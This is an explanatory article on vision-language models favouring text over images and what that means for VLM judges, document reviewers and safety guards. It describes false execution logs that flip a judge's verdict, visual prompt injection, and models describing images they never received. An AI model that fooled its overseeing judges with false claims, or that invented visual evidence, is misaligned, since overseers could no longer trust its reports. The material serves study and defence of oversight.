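# Text dominance over visual evidence in vision-language models, and its risks for image-based oversight

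## What it means for a model to follow words over the picture

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Text dominance is a failure in which the model gives the answer that text or expectation supports when the image supports a different one. It matters most where people use a VLM to check something by its appearance, such as a robot's work, a software agent's screen or a borrower's documents.

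Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, tested Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Flash on frames from a video of a two-armed robot. The robot was supposed to grasp a pen with its left arm, pass it to its right arm and place it in a blue plate, but the right arm never takes the pen. The researchers asked the model whether the scene was moving toward the goal ("Rising") or away from it ("Falling"). From the frames alone, the model answered Falling and explained that the right arm stayed open and did not grasp the pen. The researchers then added one line from a supposed execution log, the written record that an agent or its software keeps of its plans, tool calls and their reported status. According to this line, the pen had gone from the left arm to the right and into the plate. With the same frames, the model now answered Rising and cited the log as its reason.

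Zhao and Yang picked this example for its clarity. Three differently worded claims of success left the model's verdict at Falling before a fourth changed it to Rising. A repeat call with the fourth claim gave Rising again, while none of eight control lines about the logging software changed the verdict. The model had also answered Rising when it received the frames in reverse order without a log, which suggests that its original verdict depended on the visible motion.

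### How a VLM combines image and text

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on these models, divides a VLM into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. In the common design, the encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the patch and its surroundings. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide to the company's Claude models, gives the patch size as 28 by 28 pixels, so a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels becomes 69 by 39 patches, or 2,691 "visual tokens", on the models that accept it at full size. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels for GPT-6 Astra, which makes 2,040 for the same screenshot. A log line like the one about the pen takes up only a few dozen text tokens (words or pieces of words), so text can override an image even when it has far fewer tokens.

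The Qwen team publishes how its models connect the vision encoder to the language model. In Qwen3-VL, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a small network merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The model also feeds features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes a simpler process for the previous generation, Qwen 2.5 VL, in which patch vectors enter the language model's context like the vectors of any other token. The picture, the user's question and any added log therefore sit in one sequence, and this arrangement doesn't mark the picture as more trustworthy than a sentence.

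The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. If *v* stands for the visual vectors, *t* for all the text in the prompt and *y*₁ … *y*ₙ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of an answer is

p(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ | *v*, *t*) = ∏ᵢ p(*y*ᵢ | *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁, *v*, *t*).

Every factor depends on both the image *v* and the text *t*. The same is true of a verdict, which is just a very short answer. *RoboJev* (2026), a judge of robot attempts, takes the model's scores for the tokens "true" and "false" at the answer position and converts them into a probability that the robot succeeded. This single number combines whatever the image and the text contribute.

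*Don't Read the Log* (Xu, 2026), a study of judges for generated video, uses a simple model to show when text should matter most. Suppose the frames alone give the judge log-odds ℓ of accepting, and the text adds a shift *w*. The probability of acceptance moves from σ(ℓ) to σ(ℓ + *w*), where σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into probabilities. If ℓ = −2, the judge accepts 12% of the time from the frames alone, and a shift of 4 raises that to 88%. If the frames are decisive, say ℓ = −8, the same shift raises acceptance from 0.03% to just under 2%. The change is greatest near ℓ = −*w*/2. Real models may not combine evidence this simply, but the sketch explains why researchers who test judges look for near misses, attempts in which the task is almost done. A judge that rejects a false log when the robot has clearly wandered off may still accept one when the pen is a centimetre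 from the plate.

### Three routes by which words can win

The language prior is the answer that a model favours from the question and its training alone. In the notation above, it is the most probable answer when *v* is missing. Most bananas in the training text are yellow, so "yellow" is the likely answer to a question about a banana's colour even without a photograph. The model may then give the same answer when shown a green banana, even if nothing in the text is misleading.

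Accompanying text is text supplied beside the image, such as a caption, a log, the code of a web page or another model's report. The pen case is an example. Such text contains a claim about the particular scene, which can be false even when no one intends to deceive. Zhao and Yang point out that a status line inferred from a robot's controller can indicate success after the object has slipped.

In-image text is text within the image itself, such as a sign, a label, a subtitle or a banner on a web page. It reaches the language model through the encoder, mixed in with the rest of the scene. Two kinds of attack use this route. In a typographic attack, someone places misleading words in a scene so that a model misdescribes what is there. In a visual prompt injection, the words are an instruction that the model follows instead of its user's. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a warning from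 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes prompt injection in general to the lack of an enforced security boundary between instructions and data inside the prompts of current language models.

The same sentence can reach a model in more than one way, and what an operator can do about it depends on which. Xu tests a narration both as a transcript in the prompt and as a subtitle burned into the frames. The operator can delete the transcript, but to remove the subtitle, software must find it by optical character recognition (OCR), the detection and transcription of text in an image, and then cover those pixels. The operator can't delete the language prior in either way, since it comes from the model's training.

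*When Language Overrules* (2025) uses "text dominance" in a different sense, to describe how a model distributes its attention (the internal weighting of one token against another) between text and other input. A model might give most of its attention to text and still answer correctly from the image. The behavioural sense, which concerns only the answer, is the one that matters for oversight.

### Reading the words and trusting them

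A model that ignored text in images would be useless for much of the work people want from it. Drivers learn the speed limit from a road sign, and the correct answer to a question about an invoice's total is the number printed on it. OpenAI's guide lists reading visible text among the uses of its vision models, and developers deliberately train models to do it. The Qwen team's data for Qwen3-VL included 30 million images for OCR and 3 million PDF files from a public web crawl.

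So the fault is misplaced trust, and whether trust is misplaced depends on the question. When a photograph shows tools inside an open crate labelled "empty", a model can rely on the label to report what the label reads, but not to decide whether the crate is empty. Xu makes this distinction for judges, separating visual requirements that can be checked only against the frames ("the woman drinks from the mug") from process requirements that can be checked only against the log ("the agent wrote a plan before generating"). A judge is right to follow the log over the picture when checking a process requirement.

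Some accompanying text is useful even for judging a visual requirement. Xu asks where the text came from. When a video generator returns a file, its log records "success" whether or not the woman in the clip ever drinks, so that entry doesn't help distinguish a good clip from a bad one. A report from another program that examined the clip does carry information about it, and deserves trust in proportion to that program's accuracy. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, because both may reach the judge as similar-looking lines in the same log.

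### Three oversight jobs

People now give VLMs three jobs in which these differences matter. One is to check the work of computer-use agents, AI systems that operate software by clicking and typing. A VLM judge is a VLM that decides from images whether a task was done or a requirement met. For this job, it receives a record of the agent's run. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this record as containing the task instruction and, for every step, a screenshot and the agent's thought and action. The judge has to decide whether the computer reached the state the user wanted, not whether the agent claims it did. Developers use the verdicts to evaluate agents, select training data and supply rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores.

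Judges differ a good deal in how much of that record they see, and so in which text accompanies the screenshots. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs. The evaluator of WebVoyager, a system for web tasks, receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer but not the full history of actions. WebJudge receives the full history and a handful of screenshots chosen for relevance, but not the final answer. The paper's own Universal Verifier receives both the action history and the final answer, chooses screenshots separately for each criterion of success, and is instructed to give the screenshots priority over the agent's claims.

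In-image text matters most in document inspection, because the words are both the evidence and what the reviewer must question. *FCMBench* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tests for loan review, built after interviews with more than 20 senior credit reviewers. The tasks require more than copying out figures correctly. They follow the reviewers' routine of checking whether every required document is present, whether any has expired, whether they all belong to the same person, and whether the stated income is plausible given the bank statement.

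The third job is watching footage, sometimes after the event. *FailBench* (2026) notes that one robot-learning experiment can produce hundreds or thousands of attempts, too many for people to review cheaply. A judge of such attempts usually sees a sample of each recording. RoboJev takes ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last image from any others, so on a one-minute attempt almost seven seconds pass between main-camera frames. A brief slip can fall into that gap, leaving less visible evidence against a written claim. A safety guard is a VLM that watches a live feed instead and raises an alarm when it sees a hazard, so it has to decide before the outcome is known.

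### False accepts and false rejects

In all three jobs, the verdict can be wrong in two ways. A false accept means that a judge approves something that failed or a guard passes something unsafe. A false reject means that a judge rejects something that succeeded or a guard flags something safe. The following invented counts describe a judge's verdicts on 1,000 attempts.

| | Attempt succeeded | Attempt failed |
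|---|---:|---:|
| Judge approves | 665 | 60 (false accepts) |
| Judge refuses | 35 (false rejects) | 240 |
| Total | 700 | 300 |

The judge accepts 60 of the 300 failures, a false-accept rate of 20%, and rejects 35 of the 700 successes, a false-reject rate of 5%. Its overall accuracy of 90.5% does not show this difference. A judge that approved everything would be right on 70% of these attempts and would never make a false reject. The share of approvals that are wrong also depends on how many attempts succeed. On a harder task where only 100 of the 1,000 attempts succeeded, the same error rates would give 95 correct approvals and 180 false ones, so about two thirds of the approved attempts would be failures.

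Published papers often call a false accept a "false positive", but for a safety guard, which detects hazards, a false positive is a needless alarm. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a set of tests for agents that use desktop software, illustrates how false accepts and false rejects arise when the judge works from screenshots. A false accept can occur when the history makes an action look successful while another window hides the program's actual state. A false reject can occur when the agent reached the right state but then minimised the window, so the screenshot no longer shows it.

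The two errors are rarely equally harmful. In the video systems that Xu studies, a false reject wastes computing time by making the system regenerate a good clip, while a false accept ends the repair and delivers the faulty clip. FailBench describes how a wrong verdict in robot learning can become a noisy reward or a misleading evaluation, or can leave a failed attempt in the training data. Zhao and Yang add that training a robot policy on such a judge's rewards would push it to produce whatever claims get approved. False accepts are also harder to discover, since nobody has a reason to reopen a task that the judge has marked complete.

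False rejects still do harm. A lender that rejects a genuine payslip harms an honest applicant, and operators may switch off a guard that raises alarms all day. Text can also cause false rejects, as when a log wrongly reports that something failed.

### Kinds of evidence

A benchmark score alone does not show whether a model relied on the image. *MINERVA* (2025), which presents a set of questions about videos, notes that a model can also answer correctly by chance, through linguistic bias or by eliminating implausible options. Lee's *Accuracy Without Grounding* (2026) likewise challenges treating accuracy on video benchmarks as proof of visual understanding. Researchers therefore use tests that isolate the contribution of the text, the image or both. One of the simplest is the blind test, in which the model gets the visual question without the image.

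| Evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Blind tests and tests with altered pictures | Could the model reach the answer without the right image? | Whether it used the image when it had one |
| A written statement set against the picture | Which of the two does the answer follow? | How often such conflicts occur in ordinary use |
| Misleading words inside the scene | Do the words change how the model describes the objects? | Whether their meaning did it, or merely the clutter they add |
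| Studies of the model's internal processing | Was the visual evidence missing, or present and then overridden? | Whether a signal found inside the model drives its answers |
| Attacks on agents through instructions in images | Can an outsider who controls only what is on screen redirect the agent? | How often anyone tries |
| Audits of judges that work from screenshots | How far do verdicts match careful human labels, and which error is commoner? | Which part of the input caused an error, unless the audit varies it |
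| Experiments with judges and guards that watch video | Does text change verdicts about events that unfold over time? | How far wrong verdicts spread into training and rankings |
| Tests on forged and altered documents | Can the model detect that legible text is not genuine? | How it fares with forgeries made by other methods |
| Trials of remedies | What reduces reliance on text, and what does it cost when the text is right? | Whether the gain carries over to other models and tasks |

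## Tests with the picture removed or altered

Researchers were running blind tests well before today's VLMs existed. In 2017, Goyal and colleagues showed that models trained on VQA v1, an early dataset of questions about pictures, could often answer correctly from the question text alone, according to *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026). Their replacement, VQA v2, paired similar images for which the same question has different answers. A model that ignores the picture gives the same answer for both images, so it gets at most one right. In 2018, Agrawal and colleagues made the common answers in the test set different from those in the training set, so that habits learned in training would mislead a model.

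Later benchmark designers also tried filtering. MMMU-Pro, a set of 1,730 academic questions with images, leaves out questions that text-only models had solved, but much of it is still guessable.

### The Mirage study

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, examined how models respond when the image is missing and the models aren't told. The researchers wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories such as chest X-rays, handwriting and licence plates. Each question is about an image, but the researchers attached none. GPT-5 checked every reply and counted it as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor showed any uncertainty.

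The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. All confidently described visual details over 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. When the researchers added a routine instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models.

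The invented diagnoses also tend to be alarming. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, using a prompt that falsely listed an image as attached. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diagnoses of disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, together outnumbered it.

The second part of the study measured how much benchmark accuracy survives without images. Its mirage score for a model on a benchmark is

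mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%.

GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions (47.9%) correctly without images and scored 76.0% with them. Its mirage score, the share of its accuracy that it kept without images, is 47.9 ÷ 76.0, or 63%. Across six benchmarks, the four models tested (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy without images. Mirage scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks toward the top.

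The mirage score does not correct for chance. MMMU-Pro questions have four options, so random guessing would get 25% right. Dividing that by GPT-5.1's 76.0% accuracy with images gives a mirage score of 33%. If we subtract 25 points from the model's accuracy both with and without images, about 45% of its above-chance accuracy remains without them, which is still a lot for a benchmark that its designers had already filtered.

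Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading multimodal model and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison favors the text-only model because it was trained on the benchmark's own training questions and could learn their patterns. The result shows that learning such patterns can raise a test score more than knowing radiology does.

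GPT-5.1's accuracy fell when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. On MMMU-Pro, the model did better without this warning in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that assumes an image is present draws on cues that it does not use when told to guess. They call this interpretation inferential, and the warning may simply have made the model more cautious. *Mirage Probes* investigates the question by examining model internals. Under either explanation, benchmark designers who ask a model to guess, a common way to find questions that need no image, will miss some of those questions.

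The study's remedy, B-Clean, tests every model under comparison without images and removes each question that any of them gets right. The models then answer the remaining questions with images. For GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this removed 74–77% of the questions in three benchmarks and changed the models' ranking in two of them. GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA, a microscopy test, fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

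That last figure is below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options, which points to a side effect of the method. B-Clean keeps only the questions that every model answered incorrectly without the image, so a model that ignored images and repeated its blind answers would score zero on the remaining questions. The method also removes questions that models guessed correctly by luck. Three models guessing independently at random would together remove about 58% of four-option questions. Asadi and colleagues therefore present the cleaned scores as a comparison among the participating models, not as absolute measures.

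### What a blind score shows

Newer models still answer many visual questions without the image, though how many depends heavily on the test. *HumanVQA* (November 2026) gave models only the questions and answer options. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) ran 28 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 1,116 scientific questions with and without their images. Singla and colleagues tested six open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) without images, and these could answer hardly any questions.

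| Study | Model and questions | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Asadi and colleagues | GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro | 76.0% | 47.9% |
| *HumanVQA* | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.5% | 55.2% |
| *HumanVQA* | GPT-6 Luna | 88.4% | 54.3% |
| *Science Edge Evaluation* | Mean of 28 models | 35.5% | 21.0% |
| Singla and colleagues | Six open-weight models, original questions | 40–69% | 5–9% |

The last row covers only questions from existing benchmarks. Across all the blind runs, which also included harder questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about the same pictures, the same models scored between 1% and 9%. Scores that low are only possible if guessing rarely succeeds, or if models decline to answer and get no credit. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that the benefit of seeing the image also depends on the subject, with accuracy gains ranging from 1.2 to 77.3 points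 across its ten domains.

Repeating a blind test helps separate knowledge from luck. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) removed the pictures and videos from 522 tasks and ran GPT-6 Astra on them three times at maximum effort. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only four on all three attempts. Many of the passes were on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a musician could reach the orchestra's director without standing up.

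A high blind score shows that the questions are guessable, but not that a model ignores an image it receives. Suppose a model answers 480 of 1,000 questions correctly without pictures and 760 with them. The text was enough for the 480, but the model may still have relied on the picture for every one of them when it was provided. Asadi and colleagues say that they do not claim models never use images. For oversight, a high blind score from a VLM judge is therefore a warning about the test cases. If the judge can guess which tasks succeeded from their descriptions, its accuracy on them is weak evidence of how well it inspects a screen.

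### Covering and swapping the picture

Researchers test whether a model uses an image by changing the image and keeping the question the same. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) did this with seven open models on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a given object is in a photograph. The models needed the image, since all seven fell close to chance without it, with Qwen3-VL-32B dropping from 96% to 50%. But Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B needed little of it, losing only about three points of accuracy when the researchers randomly deleted 75% of the visual tokens.

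This could mean that the pictures are redundant, since a quarter of a photograph often shows what kind of room it is and what is likely to be there. The researchers therefore blacked out the object they asked about. Qwen3-VL-32B had said yes for 96% of objects that were present, and it still said yes for 90% when a mask covered exactly the object's pixels. A box that also covered the surrounding area lowered this to 74%. An exact mask leaves the object's outline visible, so neither result is clean evidence of guessing. In a stricter test, the researchers replaced the object with an unrelated one, and six models still said the original object was present in 27% to 63% of cases. The models' expectations came partly from the rest of the scene, such as a baseball player who would normally have a glove, and not only from the words of the question.

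Lan and colleagues also measured each model's preference for "yes" over "no" as log p(yes) − log p(no). Covering the object reduced this margin even when the answer stayed the same. Under the log-odds sketch in Xu's study of video judges, a misleading caption should overturn such answers more easily, but this experiment did not include one.

Swapping one whole image for another gives the clearest measure of whether a system uses the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For each question a system answered correctly, the researchers replaced the X-ray with another patient's, once with the same label for the finding and once with the opposite label. A system that reads the finding from the image should keep its answer in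 the first case and change it in the second. The score is the percentage of answers that change under the opposite-label swap minus the percentage that change under the same-label swap. Ideal use of the image scores 100 points, and a system that always gives the same answer scores zero.

Gemma-4-26B changed 53.6% of its correct answers when the label was reversed and about 22% when it was not. Qwen3-VL-32B and the medical model MedGemma-1.5-4B also followed the label to some degree, but all three models kept around half of their originally correct answers when the new X-ray made the opposite answer correct. LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes whatever the image showed. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its answers under one swap and 13.6% under the other, so its changes had little to do with the finding.

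Ordinary accuracy would have hidden much of this. In one block of 452 questions the finding was always present, so answering yes every time would have scored 100%. A text-only model scored 91.8% on that block, ahead of Gemma-4-26B. Replacing the X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat was not much more informative, because the three multimodal models that used X-rays then said no whenever they answered a question about a finding. Their accuracy depended only on how many of the correct answers were no.

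When a black rectangle covered the region that an expert had marked as the evidence, the three models in the audit changed 17.5% to 33.5% of their correct answers. Two radiologists who saw a smaller set of masked images changed 38.4% and 13.3% of theirs. Signs of disease often extend beyond the marked box, so an unchanged answer does not prove that a model ignored the image. The radiologists were more accurate on a balanced set of 200 cases, scoring 86% and 82%, compared with 50% to 73% for the models.

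An operator can't identify text-driven verdicts by looking for low confidence. Gemma-4-26B's confidence averaged 97.9% on correct answers that depended on the marked region and 99.7% on correct answers that did not. The other systems that used the image showed the same pattern.

### Pictures that contradict expectation

Other tests use pictures that, unlike swapped X-rays, are visibly odd, so that the language prior predicts a specific wrong answer. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a leg to pictures of animals, a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and a row to game boards. They then asked models to count the legs, stripes and rows, using neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

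Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all scored 100% on the unaltered pictures, but average accuracy across the five fell to 17.05% on the altered ones. For animals with an extra leg, the average was 2.12%. Of all answers, 75.7% were the familiar number that the researchers had predicted, whereas poor counting alone would produce scattered errors. Removing the background raised accuracy to 38.14% and cut the share of predicted answers to 35.12%, which again suggests that recognising a familiar scene triggers the expected answer. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

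*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo and colleagues, 2025) also puts a misleading statement into the prompt. According to Vo and colleagues' summary, the test has 600 images that defy expectation, and the leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, scored 70.0%. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) likewise reminds the model of the usual fact before asking about the picture. GPT-5's score fell from 78.3% on original images to 46.7% on altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. These drops combine the effect of the model's own expectation with the effect of reading it in the prompt, so they don't measure the language prior alone.

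Models differed widely by mid-2026. In *HoloCount*, Deng, Qiao and Wan (2026) asked 163 counting questions about pictures such as a lobster with one claw. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 73.6%, while Qwen3-VL-32B scored 42.3% and Gemma3-27B 20.2%. On 250 questions about objects that were not in the picture, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest of all the models, correctly answering zero only 55.2% of the time, compared with 96.4% for the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. A model that usually counts correctly when a picture contradicts expectations, such as that lobsters have two claws, can thus still often count absent objects, such as apples, because the question implies they are there.

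A model that gives a wrong answer about an altered picture may be unable to see the change, or it may see it and answer from habit. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, separated these causes by putting worked examples in the prompt, such as other animals with unusual numbers of legs and the correct counts. If a model can't count legs, a few examples should not teach it. With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 235B gained 27.2 points on altered pictures and only 2.9 on normal ones, so in many cases the model had the ability but its expectations had overridden it.

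The examples reduced accuracy in one task, counting legs on normal animals, by 6.3 points, perhaps because they made the model more likely to report abnormalities. Vo and colleagues had found that such examples did not help at all, and some of their models' responses disputed whether the examples were valid. The two studies used different models and sets of examples, and Wang and colleagues found smaller and less selective gains in small models, so the technique diagnoses some models better than others.

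The most recent results are much better. In November 2026, *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on WHOOPS, a collection of artificial images that defy common sense. Each model answered from expectation instead of the image on only two to four of the relevant items, too few for the study's planned check of whether a close-up of the object would restore the right answer. This is real progress, but WHOOPS dates from 2023 and may have entered training data, and a scene built to look absurd is easier to notice than one extra stripe on a shoe. The details that matter in oversight are usually small like the stripe, such as one wrong digit or an unticked box on an otherwise normal page.

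### When a missing picture goes unreported

In deployment, images also go missing by accident. Asadi and colleagues describe a silent failure in which an upload fails or an automated pipeline drops the image, and the model describes one anyway. They found that models report the missing image more often in consumer chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces that developers use. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of that difference. Automated systems are especially vulnerable because their prompts are normally written as if a screenshot is attached, whether or not it has arrived.

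Newer models still have this problem. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, only 9.2% of the 31,248 answers given without images mentioned that visual evidence was missing. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* also tested GPT-6 Astra without images. One question asked how a muddy channel had formed and what visible evidence supported the explanation. The model cited exposed roots and broken logs, although it had received no image.

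Some models do notice when the image is missing or wrong. Gemma-4-26B declined every question about whether a finding was present when it had no X-ray, and when given the cat photograph, it usually objected that the picture didn't show a chest. However, a model that notices a bad image may still fail to notice a missing one. When Lan and colleagues offered "unknown" as an answer, Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for 81% of very noisy images but never when there was no image.

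*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* offers an explanation based on training. Let *L*\* be the lowest loss (training error) that the model could reach, and *L*ₜₑₓₜ the lowest it could reach while ignoring images. If the gap *L*ₜₑₓₜ − *L*\* is very small, training hardly penalises a model that never looks, and more data of the same kind won't change that. The training data also contain no cases in which the image is absent or belongs to another question, so the model never learns to object. When the image is missing, the paper proposes, the model in effect fills the gap with an average over the images that usually accompany such a question. In the notation used earlier,

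p(*y* | *t*) ≈ Σᵥ p̂(*v* | *t*) p(*y* | *v*, *t*),

where p̂(*v* | *t*) is how likely the training data make image *v* given the text *t*. People tend to publish images because something in them is noteworthy, which would account for the surplus of diseases in the Stanford experiment.

When a screenshot fails, a VLM judge typically still has the task and the agent's own account of completing it. A confirmation page is the most likely picture to accompany that account, so the judge may approve the task and describe such a page in its reasons without having seen it. A safety guard's failure could be even harder to notice. The radiography models answered no when given noise, and a guard that did the same would answer "no hazard" for as long as its camera was broken. Neither experiment tested a judge or a guard in this situation, but if the fault occurred, the output might not reveal it.

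The surrounding software can catch the simplest case, a missing image, without querying the model. A full screenshot takes up 2,000 or more visual tokens, so the token count of a request shows whether an image was included. It won't reveal a black frame or an outdated screenshot, which take up as many tokens as the right one.

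## Experiments that set a written statement against the picture

Experiments with altered pictures show that a model's expectations can override the image. In oversight, a model often also receives a written statement about what happened, which may be false. To measure the effect of such statements, researchers pair an unaltered picture with a false statement about it and record whether the model's answer matches the statement or the picture.

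### Ten models and a false description

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested ten VLMs on 1,000 questions from each of VQAv2, DocVQA (scanned documents) and MathVista (mathematical problems with figures), and on 2,500 webpages. For every question in the first three sets, GPT-4o wrote one correct and one false description of the image. For a photograph of a pizza with green pepper, the false description mentions broccoli florets. A third version of each question used a random Wikipedia passage instead of a description. All the results come from prompts that warned the models the text might contain errors.

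The researchers first had each model answer from the image alone and from the text alone. They kept the questions on which these two answers differed, gave the model both sources and calculated

text preference ratio = answers that follow the text ÷ (answers that follow the text + answers that follow the image).

The table gives results for six of the models on VQAv2, in order of how often they followed false text.

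| Model | Ratio, false text | Ratio, correct text | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with false text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 85.5% | 86.3% | 79.5% | 28.7% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 59.4% | 88.3% | 76.3% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.4% | 89.2% | 69.8% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.2% | 13.2% | 85.5% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 27.1% | 69.0% | 78.4% | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 9.6% | 49.9% | 66.9% | 68.2% |

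A low ratio is desirable only when the text is false. GPT-4o followed correct text far more often than false text, which means it used the picture to check what it read. LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed both about equally often, so as a judge it would add almost nothing to the written report it was supposed to check.

The ratio excludes answers that match neither source. If 20 of 100 answers follow the text, 50 follow the image and 30 do neither, the ratio is 20 ÷ 70, or 29%, whether those 30 are harmless rewordings or new mistakes. Qwen2-VL-7B has nearly the same ratio as GPT-4o under false text, but its accuracy fell by 35 points, compared with 8 for GPT-4o. The ratio therefore needs to be read together with accuracy.

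The ratio also depends on the task. Under false text, Claude Sonnet's ratio was 3.2% on documents and 29.1% on mathematical figures, while GPT-4o's was 18.0% and 49.0%. The answer is usually printed on the page in a document, but a mathematical figure often requires several steps of reasoning, which may lower the model's confidence in its reading of the image.

### Page code against screenshot

The 2,500 webpages come from a brand-identification task used to detect phishing. Phishing pages are made to look like a known company's site. One defence is to ask a model which brand a page displays, look up that brand's official address and compare it with the page's address. In this experiment, the model received a screenshot and up to 5,000 characters of the page's HTML with the tags removed. The instructions named the screenshot as the primary evidence and warned that the text might contain an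 attack.

In the corrupted version, the researchers inserted the name of a nonexistent brand. If a model repeats this name, the defence fails, because an invented brand has no official address to compare. Accuracy fell from 87.4% to 41.4% for Molmo-7B-D and from 84.4% to 60.7% for Phi3.5, a small Microsoft model. It did not fall for GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet, and fell by only three points for Qwen2-VL-7B.

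This was a mild conflict because the rest of the page's text remained and could still name the real brand. When Deng and colleagues replaced all the text with unrelated Wikipedia sentences, Qwen2-VL-7B dropped from 89.7% to 70.2% and LLaVA-NeXT-7B from 78.6% to 16.3%. The replacement hurt Qwen2-VL-7B more than the false name did, so its good score with the false name may have come partly from the surrounding genuine text and not only from the screenshot.

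### What changes the preference

Telling a model whether to focus on the text or the image had little effect. Qwen2-VL-7B's average text preference ratio was 16.8% when told to focus on the text and 14.2% when told to focus on the image. The instruction to focus on the image raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy under false text from 28.7% to 34.3%, still far below its 79.5% accuracy without any text.

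LLaVA-NeXT models with larger language models followed false text less, with a ratio of 85.5% at 7 billion parameters, 74.4% at 13 billion and 67.6% at 34 billion. But the gap between following correct and false text, which opened up at 13 billion parameters, did not widen at 34 billion. Phi3.5 followed the text more when it came before the image. Irrelevant passages had more influence when they shared vocabulary with the question, which is a concern for systems that search a document store and paste the results beside an image.

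Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) had by far the largest effect. The training set had 1,000 examples, split equally among text-only tasks, ordinary visual questions, and visual questions with correct, false and irrelevant text. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy under false text on VQAv2 rose from 28.7% to 71.3%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's from 50.8% to 82.7%. However, both models made less use of correct text, and their accuracy with it fell by about five points. Without the text-only examples, models tended to reject text indiscriminately.

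The improvement carried over to documents, where Qwen2-VL-7B went from 57.5% to 84.3% when given false text, without training on that set. It carried over less well to mathematics, where the same model reached only 40.3% and LLaVA-NeXT-7B 23.5%.

Deng and colleagues suggest that text preference comes from unbalanced training data. Let *N* be the number of text-only training examples and *M* the number with images. Under their assumptions, the expected errors have upper bounds of the form

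error on text ≲ *ε*ₜₑₓₜ + *M*/(*N* + *M*) · *ε*꜀ᵣₒₛₛ + …

error on images with text ≲ *ε*ᵢₘₐ𝓰ₑ + *N*/(*N* + *M*) · *ε*꜀ᵣₒₛₛ + …

The first term in each line is the lowest error the model could reach on that kind of data. The cross-modal term *ε*꜀ᵣₒₛₛ is the largest difference in error between the two kinds of data across all settings of the model's parameters. The omitted terms shrink as the total amount of data grows. If text-only examples outnumber the others nine to one, the bound for text includes 10% of the cross-modal term and the bound for images includes 90%. A model trained this way might be less reliable on images and so come to favour text.

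The theorem only weakly supports this explanation. A higher upper bound does not imply a higher actual error, and the theorem does not describe inputs whose image and text disagree. The fine-tuning result also complicates the explanation, since 1,000 examples greatly changed a model's behaviour but hardly changed the overall balance of its training data. However, fine-tuning comes last, so it can affect behaviour more than its share of the data would suggest.

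When a model was confident in its answer from one source, the text or the image, and unsure of its answer from the other, it followed the source it was confident in. When it was unsure of both, it often gave an answer that matched neither.

### A rule for combining the two sources

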